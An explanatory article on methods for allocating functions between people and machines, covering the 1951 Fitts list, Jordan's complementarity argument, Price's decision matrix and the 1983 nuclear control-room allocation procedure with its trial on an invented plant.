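# Structured methods for allocating functions between people and machines, their record of use, and what it predicts for AI agents

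## What is function allocation, and why was the Fitts list not enough?

In system design, function allocation means deciding which functions people will carry out, which machines will carry out, and which the two will share. Designers face this decision wherever people work with automatic equipment, such as in cockpits, air traffic control centres and power station control rooms. Psychologists and engineers have been trying to make the process orderly since the early 1950s. The decision has arisen again with AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to take a series of actions with tools towards a goal, because someone must decide which actions the program may take alone.

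Function allocation means deciding which of a system's functions people will perform and which machines will perform. A function is something the system must accomplish, whoever or whatever does it. In an example that Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, borrows from earlier researchers, someone needs copies of a ten-page document for five people. The person and the photocopier together have three functions, which are to reproduce the pages, sort them into sets and fasten each set. A task is more concrete. "Push the stapler through the top left corner" is a task, and it exists only because somebody decided that a person would do the fastening. Inagaki's copier has three modes (sort and staple, sort only, or neither), so the user allocates the functions again with each job. Even in the most automatic mode, the user has to spend time selecting the mode on a touch panel.

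In practice, people use the term more loosely. Usability BoK's *Function Allocation*, an entry in an online usability reference, treats "task allocation" as a synonym. *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions* (Pulliam, Price and colleagues, 1983) separates function allocation from interface design, which determines the displays and controls, and from job design, which distributes the human tasks among positions. For example, deciding that a person will staple doesn't settle where the stapler sits or whether the clerk or the manager does the stapling.

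### The list of 1951

Accounts of function allocation usually start with a report on air traffic control. In 1950 the US Air Navigation Development Board paid for a long-range plan of research on the human side of its future control system. A group of ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University wrote the plan, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951). They had to guess what pilots and controllers would do in a system that did not yet exist. They sketched four possibilities, ranging from a fully automatic system with no operators to one in which people still made the decisions, with better displays and computers to help them. They thought it would be easier to choose if psychologists could say in general what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. They wrote eleven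 statements to that effect, now called the Fitts list.

| Who did it better in 1951 | Ability | Reason or illustration in the report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | Detecting very faint light or sound | The eye can pick out the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night |
| Humans | Perceiving patterns | People know their own car from any angle, dusty or clean |
| Humans | Improvising and working flexibly | People try many solutions to a problem; a machine tries only those its designer planned |
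| Humans | Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | People fit new memories into the mass of what they already know |
| Humans | Reasoning inductively | The original idea behind Einstein's theory |
| Humans | Exercising judgment | A controller meets a new emergency by drawing on similar ones |
| Machines | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly | A person needs more than 0.1 seconds to start moving a control, even in ideal conditions |
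| Machines | Repetitive, routine work | Machines make fewer errors and do not get bored |
| Machines | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely | People have trouble clearing their short-term memory |
| Machines | Reasoning deductively, including computation | A machine can check every deduction from a set of postulates, though people must supply the postulates |
| Machines | Doing many things at once | A person can attend to only one hard problem at a time |

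(The report's own summary separates speed from power, so a reader who starts there will count six machine advantages.)

Fitts and his co-authors were more cautious about the list than its later reputation suggests. They compared people only with "present-day machines" and wrote that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". Their caution was justified, because software now recognises faces and infers general rules from examples, so at least two entries in the human half of the table are out of date. They also described their statements as a starting point and admitted that some of what they offered on the subject was little better than informed opinion.

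Elsewhere in the chapter, Fitts and colleagues list issues they knew were important but deliberately set aside. One was cost. They supposed that, for a fixed budget, one combination of people and machines is probably the most efficient, but they did not look for it. Another was skill, since a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose the ability to fly by hand. They also mentioned the length of working life, because many controllers had told them that fifteen years was a long time to last in the job.

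The same chapter also contains advice that is hard to reconcile with the list. Fitts and colleagues thought people were poor monitors who grow bored and inattentive when they have little to do, and they wanted human tasks to be active and interesting. Where safety was at stake, they preferred that machines monitor people. But if a designer follows the list literally and gives every routine activity to the machine, the operator is left mostly watching, which is the work the chapter warns against giving to people. Readers who see only the list's eleven statements miss this warning.

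### What the list leaves out

A designer using the Fitts list to design a real control room gets stuck early because the list contains no procedure. It does not cover how finely to divide the system into functions, what to do with a function that needs both speed and judgment, or how to check afterwards whether the allocation works. Fitts and colleagues acknowledged that few rules existed for such decisions and listed research on them first among their recommendations.

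Even a simple comparison of people and machines requires facts that the list does not supply. Inagaki cites the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who observed that anyone using the list needs data about the particular context, and that such data mostly do not exist. An office manager would need to know whether a particular stapling unit jams more often than a particular clerk makes mistakes, even if machines are better at routine work in general.

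"Better" is also purely relative. The clerk and the copier can both produce five sets of ten pages, and a small difference in speed is a poor reason to choose one over the other. Both may also be bad at a task. In 1951, watching an automatic system for unforeseen faults looked like such a case, because the person's attention would drift and the machine could react only to what its designer had thought of. In such cases, the sensible response is to change the system so that neither has to do the work, but a two-column list has no place for that answer. Price's later decision matrix addresses this by rating human and machine performance separately.

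The Fitts list also leaves out the operator's job as a whole. It compares people and machines one ability at a time, so a designer can follow it faithfully and still leave the operator with unrelated tasks that don't form a coherent job. Functions also depend on one another. Fitts and colleagues themselves noted that a controller who takes over in an emergency cannot decide intelligently without having understood the traffic at that moment and shortly before it. Automating routine tracking therefore affects how well a person can later perform the emergency function, even though a designer using the list would allocate the two separately, each to whichever performs it better. Pulliam and colleagues described the same problem in automated plants, where operators may be unable to follow events or intervene usefully when they have to.

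### Jordan's objection

Improving the list might resolve these complaints, but in 1963 Nehemiah Jordan argued in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* that comparing people with machines was itself the mistake.

To compare a person with a machine at some function, a designer has to describe both in the same terms, which in practice are engineering terms such as speed, force, accuracy and capacity. But once a designer can describe the human contribution that exactly, an engineer can in principle build a device that does it as well or better. A designer who carries the comparison through will therefore always remove the person. Yet working systems still needed people, and Jordan concluded that people and machines are complementary. Machines are consistent but inflexible and people are flexible but inconsistent, so a good design uses each to make up for what the other lacks. Sheridan, quoted by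 Inagaki, takes this to mean that designers should discard the comparison but keep the facts about what each does best.

The argument's step from "we can describe it exactly" to "we can do without the person" is too quick, since the machine may cost more than it is worth. The argument also applies less to the 1951 report than to a mechanical use of its list. Most of the human half of the list consists of abilities, such as judgment and improvisation, that nobody at the time could describe in engineering terms, and the report's foreword includes a reviewer's warning against relying only on a "machine" model of human behaviour.

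In practice, complementarity does not tell designers whether to assign a particular function to a person or a machine. Price and Pulliam, in *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems*, a paper for a NASA workshop, agreed with Jordan that designers should treat people and machines as complementary components rather than as competitors. In the same paper, they set out a step-by-step procedure for allocating functions. They evidently saw no contradiction, and there is none as long as the allocation depends on more than whether a person or a machine performs the function better.

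Dekker and Woods (2002) rejected every method that works by substitution, which treats a function as a fixed piece of work that a designer can move from person to machine. They argued that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so the work itself changes when it is moved. They wanted designers to ask how to make people and automation work together. The photocopier is a small example, since automating the stapling removed one task and created another at the touch panel. Pulliam and colleagues largely agreed that each new system creates tasks for people while relieving them of others, but drew the milder conclusion that designers should allocate, test and allocate again. The two groups disagreed about whether designers can predict and correct those side effects well enough, function by function, to make allocation worthwhile.

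### Three simple rules

Designers without an elaborate method still follow some rule, stated or not. Inagaki distinguishes three such rules, using a classification that William Rouse published in 1991.

Comparison allocation applies the Fitts list literally, giving each function to whichever performs it better, the person or the machine. Inagaki thinks operators may find it kinder than the alternatives, since it at least considers what people are good at, but a person's advantage over the machine may not last through a shift. People tire, and they do worse under time pressure.

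Under leftover allocation, designers automate everything that technology can automate and leave people the rest. In the office, the copier would reproduce, sort and staple, and the clerk would clear paper jams and feed in odd-sized originals, whether or not those duties suited a clerk. Pulliam and colleagues thought designers often did something close to this without noticing that they had made a decision. In their view, designers automated whatever was easy to automate, including work that people might do better, and tended not to automate the tasks that burdened operators most. Building the hardware then fixed the allocation.

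Economic allocation picks the cheaper option. If the stapling unit costs more than the clerk's time, the clerk staples, even though the technology is available. This rule can therefore leave a person with work that the leftover rule would have automated. Inagaki faults both rules for ignoring human characteristics. Operators may be unsure whether a function is their responsibility or the automation's, and neither rule makes a satisfying job likely.

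All three rules also fix the allocation permanently, and Inagaki uses an airliner to show why that is a problem. Flying it includes lateral navigation (where the aircraft goes on the map) and vertical navigation (how high it flies). Pilots usually handle both during takeoff. During the climb they may keep lateral navigation and let the automation manage vertical navigation, during the cruise they often hand over both, and during the descent they may take one back. A permanent allocation would have to automate both functions, neither, or only one of them, and none of these options is practical. The allocation therefore has to specify when the pilots or the automation perform each function.

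### The methods that followed

Some researchers responded to the list's shortcomings by writing longer lists. Price and Pulliam mention two from 1974 and another from 1980. Other researchers built computer simulations of operators, including SAINT (1975) and the Human Operator Simulator (1979). Price and Pulliam judged that most of the more elaborate tools either never reached a working form or required large amounts of reference data that did not exist. The original list stayed in circulation throughout because it was short and easy to understand.

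Three families of method went further than the Fitts list. One of them, the matrix-and-procedure family, goes back to a model that Price and Tabachnick produced for NASA in 1968, in which designers propose an allocation and then test it. In 1983, Pulliam and colleagues turned the model into a sequence of steps for nuclear control rooms and added the chart that became Price's decision matrix.

In criteria-based methods, designers judge or score the options against stated criteria. Usability BoK lists typical ones, including error rates, fatigue, cost, ethical issues and whether people want to do the work. The families of methods overlap, because Pulliam and colleagues also attached a numerical "goodness of allocation" score to their procedure.

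In sociotechnical methods, designers plan technology, jobs and the organisation of work together. One such method is KOMPASS, a Swiss method that Grote and colleagues described in 2000. Inagaki cites it as an example of the complementary approach that Jordan had called for.

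## How does Price's decision matrix work?

Price's decision matrix is a chart on which designers rate people and machines separately. The horizontal axis shows how well people would perform a function, and the vertical axis shows how well a machine would. Designers plot each function as a point, and the region where it lands suggests who should perform the function, or whether to redesign it. Price, who had helped develop the matrix for nuclear control rooms, presented it again in a 1985 article in the journal *Human Factors*.

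### Two ratings instead of one

People and machines can both be good at a job or both be bad at it, though designers sometimes assume that a machine must do well whatever people do badly. Pulliam and colleagues give an example of each case. People and machines are both very good at sorting objects by size at low speed, and in 1983 neither was well suited to weighing many competing values against one another.

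A single scale from "best for people" to "best for machines" would put both sorting and value weighing in the middle, since neither side has an advantage in either job. Price's matrix rates people and machines separately, so sorting lands in the top right corner of the chart and value weighing in the bottom left.

Pulliam and colleagues first draw this space with a diagonal line from the bottom left corner to the top right. The two ratings are equal along the line, the machine is better above it, and people are better below it, so the line reproduces the comparison in the Fitts list. They warn that this comparison is not enough to decide who should perform a function. In the bottom left corner, where both ratings are low, a function may be impossible to perform safely. They place piloting an aircraft in the early days of flying there. In the top right corner, where both ratings are high,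 the choice hardly matters.

### The regions

They turn the space into a decision matrix by adding a minimum acceptable rating for people, another for machines, and a band around the diagonal where the two ratings are close. The text gives the number of regions as five but lists six, perhaps because one of them is the overlap of two others. Liu, Zuo and Zhang (2011) report in *Human-Machine Function Allocation In Information Systems* that the 1985 version has six zones.

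| Region | Ratings | What the designers do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automation unacceptable | Machine below its minimum, people above theirs | Give the function to people by default |
| Human unacceptable | People below their minimum, machine above its own | Give it to the machine |
| Both unacceptable | Both below their minimum | Redesign it, or include it only as a last resort |
| Human preferred | Both acceptable, people substantially better | Give it to people unless something else overrides |
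| Automation preferred | Both acceptable, machine substantially better | Ordinarily give it to the machine |
| Either acceptable | Both acceptable, little difference | Decide on other grounds, such as cost, worker preferences or experience with proven designs |

When automation is unacceptable, designers give the function to people, even if they are only just good enough at it. This resembles leftover allocation, except that the matrix also sets a minimum for human performance. If people fall below it, the designers have to change the function instead of giving it to an operator who will probably fail.

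"Either acceptable" means that a person or a machine could do the whole job. The chart has no region for shared functions, although Pulliam and colleagues expected people and machines to share most functions. When parts of a function need different treatment, they split it and place each part on the chart separately. For example, "respond to a leak" might become "detect the leak", which suits a machine, and "decide whether to shut down", which suits a person.

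### Why the chart has no numbers

Pulliam and colleagues put no numbers on either axis. They also don't specify the minimum ratings or how large an advantage must be to count as substantial. They argue that each rating combines many variables that are hard to measure, and that the boundaries can't sensibly be given values when the axes have no scale.

Human factors specialists write a description of how well people could meet the function's critical demands, taking into account any decisions already made about crew size and training. Engineers write a similar description for automation, identifying the steps that would be hard or expensive to automate.

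The 1983 report has appendices on human reaction times, strength, and tolerance of heat and radiation. Analysts can use these data to identify jobs that are beyond anyone's capacity, which helps them locate the human minimum. The data are much less useful for rating a function above that minimum, particularly in a control room, where most of the work is interpreting instruments and planning actions. Pulliam and colleagues found almost no measured data on such mental tasks.

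Leaving out the numbers avoids false precision but gives designers little guidance. Liu and colleagues complain that Price never explained how to judge the two kinds of performance, and conclude that engineers can hardly use the matrix in practice.

### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented, and Pulliam and colleagues propose nothing like them. Suppose designers rate people and machines from 0 to 10 on each of four functions in a power station control room. They treat any rating below 3 as unacceptable, and prefer one over the other only if its rating is at least 1.5 times as high.

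| Function | People | Machine | Reasoning | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnose an unfamiliar fault | 8 | 4 | Both acceptable; 8 ÷ 4 = 2 | Human |
| Keep the level in a tank steady | 6 | 7 | Both acceptable; 7 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.17 | Either |
| Close a valve within half a second | 2 | 6 | People below the minimum | Machine |
| Find a slow leak that no instrument measures | 2 | 2 | Both below the minimum | Redesign |

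For the leak, redesign might mean fitting a new sensor, which would raise both ratings. A designer who looked only at the difference between the ratings would miss the need for redesign, because the difference is zero, as it would be if the person and the machine both performed the function perfectly.

The result for the tank depends on the designers' choice of 1.5 as the ratio that counts as "substantially better". If they lower it to 1.1, the machine's small advantage is enough to move the function from "either" to "machine", even though they have learned nothing new about the tank or its operators. A team that wanted more automation could therefore get it by choosing a lower ratio.

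Ratios also depend on where a scale starts. On a scale from 0 to 10, a function rated 4 for people and 6 for the machine goes to the machine, because 6 is 1.5 times 4. If the same scale ran from 1 to 11, the ratings would be 5 and 7, and the ratio of 1.4 would put the function in "either". The 1983 report describes the edges of the middle band as lines of constant proportional difference, which implies a ratio. But it labels the low end of the chart "unsatisfactory" in one drawing and "impossible" in another, which are different starting points. This supports the decision to leave the numbers out.

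### What can overrule the matrix

The matrix treats people and machines only as parts of a control system. Pulliam and colleagues allow designers to overrule it because of cost, legal restrictions or worker preferences, or because nobody can build the ideal allocation. In the example, a licensing rule might require a person to approve every restart of a pump, even if a machine would decide more reliably.

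These considerations still affect the chart to some extent. Engineers include cost when they rate automation, so cost can count against an expensive device twice, first in its rating and again when the team considers cost separately. Pulliam and colleagues also place functions that the law requires a machine to perform in the "human unacceptable" region, even when people could perform them well, and functions that a labour agreement reserves for people in "automation unacceptable". Someone reading the finished chart could not tell a physical limit from a rule that might change, which is one reason to keep a written record of each decision, as they recommend.

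The chart also makes people and machines look interchangeable when their ratings are equal. Pulliam and colleagues reject this idea elsewhere in the report, arguing that people must keep ultimate control of what they build and that operators need to know what is happening whenever a machine takes over.

They illustrate the second point with the pressurizer, the vessel that keeps a reactor's coolant under pressure. An automatic device holds the coolant in it at a set level. If a small leak begins, the device replaces the lost coolant from reserves. The operator may notice nothing until an alarm sounds, and may then call for more coolant from reserves that are already empty. The device could deserve a high rating for holding the level as long as it could, but the rating would not show that it had also kept the operator from noticing the leak. For this reason, the full procedure allows designers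 to give a function back to people to keep them informed, even where the matrix favours the machine.

### Forecasts and combined ratings

Designers rate performance in a plant that does not yet exist, so both ratings are forecasts. Suppose each rating in the example could be wrong by one point. The true ratings for diagnosing faults might be 7 for people and 5 for the machine, which would move the task to "either". For the tank they might be 5 and 8, which would move it to "machine". For the leak they might be 3 and 3, and then there would be no redesign. Only the valve would keep its result under any errors of this size.

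Pulliam and colleagues accept that the forecasts are uncertain. To compensate, they want a panel of engineers, human factors specialists and experienced operators to make the judgments, drawing on experience with similar systems, and they want designers to test and revise each allocation repeatedly. The panel would face several hundred decisions in each round, so they advise it to decide quickly and let the team leader settle disagreements. They think repeated testing is more useful than perfecting each decision.

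This answer is reasonable for a reactor that closely resembles earlier ones, but weaker for a new kind of system, because there is less experience to draw on. Pulliam and colleagues note that even in established industries, companies had usually not recorded how well people performed, so the panel might have to rely on its members' memories. The early tests are also mostly analysis on paper, since there is nothing to try out, and they depend on the same sort of expert judgment as the original ratings. They can catch careless mistakes but are less likely to catch a mistake that all the experts share.

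Each rating also combines many qualities. An operator might be excellent at recognising a fault but slow to respond to it, and a single point on the chart doesn't show the difference. Pulliam and colleagues did not think a formula could solve this, writing that "there is no cookie cutter". They tell designers to break the function into mental and physical steps, describe the difficult ones and then use their judgment. In their paper for NASA, Price and Pulliam also wrote that the decisions "remain judgmental" even with the method's aids.

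Liu and colleagues tried to supply the missing formula with the analytic hierarchy process, in which experts compare options two at a time and a calculation turns their answers into weights. They tested it on a system for choosing reviewers of research projects at the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Committee. Three experts there compared choosing reviewers entirely by hand with choosing them entirely by computer. The combined weights were 0.588 for people and 0.411 for the machine, which Liu and colleagues plotted as a point on Price's chart.

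One expert's answers show how much the result depends on the weight given to each criterion. This expert judged people better at completing the task correctly and the computer much better on efficiency and user satisfaction, with no difference on cost. Effectiveness, which includes correctness, received 61% of the weight, and people scored 0.54 to the computer's 0.46. If the expert had made the same comparisons but given effectiveness, efficiency, satisfaction and cost equal weight, the computer would have scored about 0.62 to people's 0.38.

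A more basic problem is that the two weights always add up to 1, apart from rounding, so a higher weight for people means a lower one for the machine. All functions therefore fall on one line across the chart, from the top left to the bottom right, and none can be excellent for both or terrible for both. This brings back the assumption that Price designed the matrix to remove, even though Liu and colleagues call it an error in their own review of his work. In the 1983 report, the middle of the chart means that either people or the machine could do the whole job. Liu and colleagues' point fell there, but they concluded that users should set restrictions, let the computer propose reviewers and then adjust the list. That may be a sensible way to choose reviewers, but it shares the work between them.

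Numerical methods have not replaced judgment since the 1983 report. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, reviewed 123 later sources on allocation. About 39% described qualitative methods, 24% quantitative ones and 27% a mixture. They found that the quantitative methods did not tend to be meaningfully newer.

### One function at a time

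The matrix places each function separately, but an operator has to perform all the assigned functions together. People might rate 7 on each of ten functions, and an operator might still fail if five of them arose in the same minute. The ratings can also change as the design develops. Fitts and colleagues had seen that automating routine control leaves operators less able to take over in an emergency, so it lowers people's rating for the emergency function even though the function itself hasn't changed.

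Pulliam and colleagues knew that they were simplifying. They call the approach "series analysis" and use it to reach a good first allocation quickly. The team should not ignore obvious conflicts with earlier decisions, but it leaves the full examination of combined effects to a later evaluation, after which functions can go back for redesign. This keeps the first round manageable, but the team finds some problems only after making hundreds of decisions. If the evaluation shows that an operator has too much to do, the matrix is little help in choosing which function to move, since each placement may be correct when considered alone.

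## How does the full procedure propose and test an allocation?

The decision matrix is part of a longer method, the hypothetical-deductive procedure, in which a design team proposes an allocation, tests it, and redesigns anything that fails. Price and Pulliam thought that earlier methods only helped designers propose an allocation, not test it. The team first tests the allocation by deduction from the design documents, but once a mock-up or prototype exists, they can test that instead.

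### Where allocation comes in the design

Pulliam and colleagues place the procedure within 26 steps of plant design, most of them ordinary engineering.

| Steps | What the designers do |
| --- | --- |
| 1–5 | Set out what the plant must do, choose a general engineering concept and a general role for people, appoint the team and organise the records |
| 6–10 | Divide the plant's work into functions; for each one, choose a kind of equipment and work out what will need controlling |
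| 11 | Propose an allocation |
| 12–18 | Plan maintenance, crew, training and procedures, and check that everything fits together |
| 19 | Test the allocation |
| 20–25 | Add any results from practical tests, evaluate the engineering and the human organisation, score the allocation, and either finish or go back |
| 26 | Keep a shared record of the design throughout |

To find the functions in step 6, the designers list the plant's subsystems against the states the plant can be in, such as running, shut down, under maintenance or partly failed. The turbine does nothing while the plant is shut down, so they cross out that combination. The ventilation system either runs normally or is sealed to contain radiation. The designers provisionally group closely related entries into functions. If they can't find suitable equipment, an acceptable allocation and a workable crew for a function, they divide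 the plant's work differently and try again.

The engineers choose a general kind of equipment before anyone allocates the function. Some system theorists of the time wanted designers to define every function in abstract terms before considering solutions. Pulliam and colleagues thought this unrealistic, because people can only imagine future machines by adapting past ones. They were probably right about how engineers think, but their order means that the allocation team always responds to equipment somebody else has chosen. Pulliam and colleagues insist that the engineers change the equipment if the team can't find an acceptable human organisation to go with it, but this safeguard depends on the engineers still being willing to do so.

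### Proposing an allocation

Step 11 has 19 smaller steps. The team takes one function at a time and first checks whether a machine must do it. This is the case if the conditions would injure a person, the job must be done faster than people can work, or the law or a safety policy requires automation. For these functions, the engineers then judge whether a machine could do the work reliably, in time and at a reasonable cost. If it could, the team assigns it the whole function. Otherwise, the team has to divide the function, redefine it or ask for different equipment.

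Next, the team considers whether a person must do the work. A law or labour agreement might require it, or there might be no feasible machine. Pulliam and colleagues also reserve functions for people if they involve deciding what the plant produces or whether it runs at all. The human factors specialists check that a person could do the job, and if it is impossible, it again goes back for redesign. If only part of a function has to go to a person or a machine, the team splits the function.

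Many of the plant's functions usually remain to be allocated. For these, the specialists break the work into eight kinds of activity: monitoring, sensing, processing information, interpreting it, making decisions, remembering, operating controls and communicating. To save time, they concentrate on activities that might be difficult for a person and on how many actions the function demands in a given time. This analysis and the engineers' matching analysis of automation supply the two ratings for the decision matrix. If a function is too large or contains parts that need different treatment, the team divides it. Otherwise, if either people or machines would clearly perform it better, the team assigns it to them.

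Many functions need both a person and a machine. The team divides these functions by stage of information processing, automating some stages and leaving the rest to the operator. An alarm can detect a high temperature, and a computer can analyse the readings and suggest what to do next. A display can hold a message until the operator cancels it, so the operator does not have to remember it. An automatic controller can keep the temperature at the level the operator has chosen.

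The team then looks for useful work to give people. The crew is on site and paid in any case, so Pulliam and colleagues think it reasonable to assign them some tasks that a machine could do equally well. The aims are to keep operators familiar with the plant, make the job more satisfying and spend less on automation. The team chooses tasks for times when operators are not fully occupied, and leaves out anything trivial, demeaning or hard enough to cause errors. Without those exclusions, the team could use the savings to justify giving people any chore that was expensive to automate.

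The team then reconsiders the tasks it has given to machines, to check whether this would make operators lose track of the plant. If a function is still unallocated, either a person or a machine could perform it, and the team decides on other grounds, such as cost.

Finally, the team adds whatever support each allocation needs. For a function given to people, this might be a clearer display, or a control that keeps the plant stable if the operator fails to act. For a function given to a machine, the team specifies what people will still do. They need enough information and control to intervene in an emergency, and they keep authority over what the plant produces and when. People therefore almost always keep some role in an automated function. Pulliam and colleagues make an exception for safety systems that operators can watch but not fully control. They treat these functions as allocated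 to the people who designed the system or made its rules, who decided in advance how it would respond.

Pulliam and colleagues give a sample of the kind of document the procedure would produce, though they do not work an example through all 19 steps. The sample covers the heating, cooling and ventilation of a building beside the reactor. Thermostats and fans keep the air at the right temperature, and the equipment filters radiation from the exhaust. The operator recognises abnormal conditions, keeps a log, starts the emergency fans and telephones another worker to change the thermostats with the seasons. A program controls the dampers, the flaps that direct the air, in normal running, but the operator resets them if radiation leaks. As the designers divide the functions further, they can give more of the individual actions wholly to either a person or a machine.

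### Keeping the operator's understanding current

The purpose of reconsidering automated tasks is to provide what Pulliam and colleagues call cognitive support. Operators work from a mental model of the plant, which is their memory of how it is built, how it usually behaves and what state it was last in. They use it to interpret instruments, predict the effects of control actions and diagnose faults. Operators who control the plant by hand keep the model current without trying, because they have to think about the plant before each action. When a machine takes over, they only watch, so they learn more slowly, their attention may drift, and they are less effective in an emergency.

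Operators may not take in a display they never have to act on, so Pulliam and colleagues require designers both to supply the right information and to give operators tasks that make them use it. The automatic controls also need to detect what the operator has done, or the operator and the controls may push the plant in opposite directions.

This requirement partly answers Dekker and Woods's objection that automation changes the work it is supposed to take over. Pulliam and colleagues had identified one such change, the operator's loss of understanding, and required designers to look for it. But early in a project, designers have little information beyond the general engineering concept and experience with similar plants.

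Cognitive support can also conflict with performance if the machine would do the task better. When the team looks for useful work for the crew, Pulliam and colleagues restrict the choice to tasks that people and machines would both do well. They set no such limit when the team takes work back from a machine to keep operators informed, so the team must judge how much performance to give up. They also don't say how to measure whether operators have enough support. For the later test of cognitive support, they explain why mental models matter and then refer the team to the general method of expert discussion.

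### Who decides

An engineering psychologist, or someone with similar experience, normally chairs the allocation team. The chair should belong to neither the engineering design team nor the human factors team, although the head of the whole project may take the role. At least one engineer and one human factors specialist also take part. The engineers explain the equipment and its demands on users, and the specialists estimate the effects on the crew and the cost of meeting the crew's needs. The chair makes the final decision, even against the majority, and records the reasons and any important disagreement.

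Each proposal should take only a few minutes, and the team is lenient because it expects to correct the allocation later. In step 19 the team is strict, and a function fails unless the team is reasonably certain that the allocation is good and that the equipment and crew can support it. Pulliam and colleagues do not require different people to carry out the test, so a chair could end up judging an allocation they had imposed, with the stricter standard as the only safeguard.

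The procedure relies on judgment throughout, partly because psychologists had few measurements of mental work. In step 19, the team must estimate the abilities of a crew that nobody has hired yet. Some decisions also trade safety against cost or electricity production, and better measurements would not settle how much each is worth.

Later teams also need the written record of each decision, because they can see which valves in a finished plant are automatic but not which alternatives the designers rejected. Pulliam and colleagues also describe projects in which separate contractors lost track of one another's work. Some developers of training simulators, for example, used old data long after the engineers had changed the real displays.

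The procedure takes time from expensive people. Pulliam and colleagues defend the cost by saying that human error caused about half of the accidents leading to a release of radiation, while less than 10% of design effort went into the human role. These figures are a good reason to pay more attention to operators, but they don't show that this procedure would prevent the errors, since operators can also make mistakes because of poor training or badly arranged controls.

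### The six tests

In step 19, the team puts the proposed allocation through six tests.

| Test | What the team asks |
| --- | --- |
| 19.1 Core performance | Can operators sense, remember, decide and act as their functions require? |
| 19.2 Human performance | Can they do so as people with physical, emotional and social needs, given the length of the shift, the stress and the working conditions? |
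| 19.3 Cost | Is the balance of spending on equipment and people acceptable, and can the project deliver what it assumes? |
| 19.4 Human factors structure | Will there be enough people, with the right training, supervision and procedures? |
| 19.5 Cognitive support | Will operators know enough about the state of the plant? |
| 19.6 Job satisfaction | Will people stay satisfied with the job? |

The first test has two rounds. The team first considers each function as if one operator had nothing else to do. Then, for each state of the plant, such as an emergency shutdown, it considers everything the crew would have to do at once. The second round is meant to catch overload that designers can miss when they place functions on the matrix one by one.

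More automation is only one way to relieve an overloaded crew. The team can return a function to step 6 to divide it differently, step 9 to choose other equipment, step 11 to change the allocation, or step 14 to plan for a larger or better-trained crew. The team then repeats the cycle in more detail until every function passes.

The cost test includes a warning about training. Designers may give people a difficult function on the assumption that they will practise on a good simulator. If money runs short, Pulliam and colleagues expect managers to cut the simulator before the main equipment. The operators then have a job that made sense only with training they never received. The team therefore has to consider whether each assumption is likely to hold if the budget is cut, as well as whether it would work.

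### A trial on an imaginary plant

Pulliam and colleagues developed the procedure for new plants when construction in the United States had almost stopped. They expected the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US regulator that had paid for the work, to be more interested in finding unsafe allocations in existing control rooms. Step 11 could not help with this because the designers had already made their choices, so Pulliam and colleagues adapted the tests in step 19. They dropped three of the six tests: cost, because the owners had already spent the money; crews and training, because the regulator had other ways to check them; and job satisfaction, because a survey could measure it.

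They also doubted that the owner of a working plant would let outsiders in to look for weaknesses, so they invented a plant, Grand Tower No. 2, from parts of real designs. They had a mock-up of a control panel at the vendor's offices and documents for the ventilation system of an existing reactor design, which they altered to hide the design's identity. Members of the design staff stood in for operators.

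One function was to supply filtered air to parts of a building beside the reactor at the right flow rate. Analysts identified this function by breaking down the ventilation system level by level until they could say what the equipment did and what the operator did. The operator had to respond to a computer display, acknowledge alarms, check that the fan had started properly and operate its switch. For each action, an analyst used a standard list to mark what the operator would have to do mentally and physically, such as detecting, comparing or remembering. The totals gave a profile of the demands on the operator.

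Three human factors analysts then met as a panel, with a design engineer to answer questions. They concluded that the function was fairly simple but that its alarms made it hard to perform. During an emergency shutdown, operators would have to interpret many alarms and readings about the air supply while trying to make the reactor safe. The panel wanted a machine to interpret the alarms. It also thought the alarms would cause needless stress, since most could wait, but it found no significant problem with cognitive support.

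A plant engineer disagreed about the alarms, arguing that the plant had no more than was usual in the industry and that they did not confuse well-trained operators. The panel had no agreed standard for settling the matter. The engineer was comparing the plant with other plants, while the analysts were considering how much an operator could handle, and a number of alarms that was normal for the industry could still be too many for an operator. Pulliam and colleagues acknowledge that they had not worked out how to rate the seriousness of a problem or where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable.

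The panel applied the three tests to each of five functions, which gave 15 results. It found no significant problem in eight and wrote a criticism for each of the other seven.

| Function | Core performance | Human performance | Cognitive support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supply filtered air at the right flow | Alarms demand too much interpretation | Needless alarms add stress | No significant problem |
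| Keep discharged air at 50°F or above | No significant problem | No significant problem | No significant problem |
| Keep discharged air at 104°F or below | No significant problem | Alarms are likely to come during other emergencies | Operators probably understand the system too poorly |
| Filter radioactive particles from exhaust air | No significant problem | After an alarm, the operator must telephone to learn the filters' status | No significant problem |
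| Test whether part of the system can hold negative pressure | Displays are more complex than the equipment | No significant problem | Operators cannot promptly report the pressure status |

The panel wanted a computer to display the status of the exhaust filters, so that operators would not have to telephone. But for high temperatures, it wanted operators to intervene more often during normal running, so that they would understand how the cooling worked. Designers who only compared human and machine performance would have had little reason to suggest the extra intervention. It is also compatible with the panel's worry about high-temperature alarms, because it would not add work during the emergencies in which those alarms occur.

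The criticisms vary in strength. The analysts could judge the number and complexity of the alarms from documents and the control panel. But Grand Tower had no operators, so the reviewers' statement that operators could not describe how a function worked was not based on a real crew's performance. The findings about cognitive support show what a reviewer might write, but they are weak evidence of what operators in a real control room would understand. Pulliam and colleagues also considered their form for cognitive support the least satisfactory of the three.

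Pulliam and colleagues had hoped to find functions that cut across the plant's systems, but the functions closely followed the way engineers had already divided up the equipment. A review organised this way could miss difficulties that arise between systems, such as an operator having to cross the room from one set of controls to another, unless the panel looked for them separately. They also thought their analysis had been needlessly complex, even though it covered only five functions of a single system.

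In their paper for NASA, Price and Pulliam expected to apply the finished method to a real case in the nuclear industry. The trial on Grand Tower fell well short of this. Nobody used step 11 to allocate anything, so the trial provided no evidence about whether the procedure helps designers produce a better control room. Pulliam and colleagues also said their review method was not ready for regulators and still needed field trials, examples of good and bad allocations for comparison, calibration on real plants and an objective standard of acceptability. They suggested trying the design method on the redesign of an existing control room, or in another industry.

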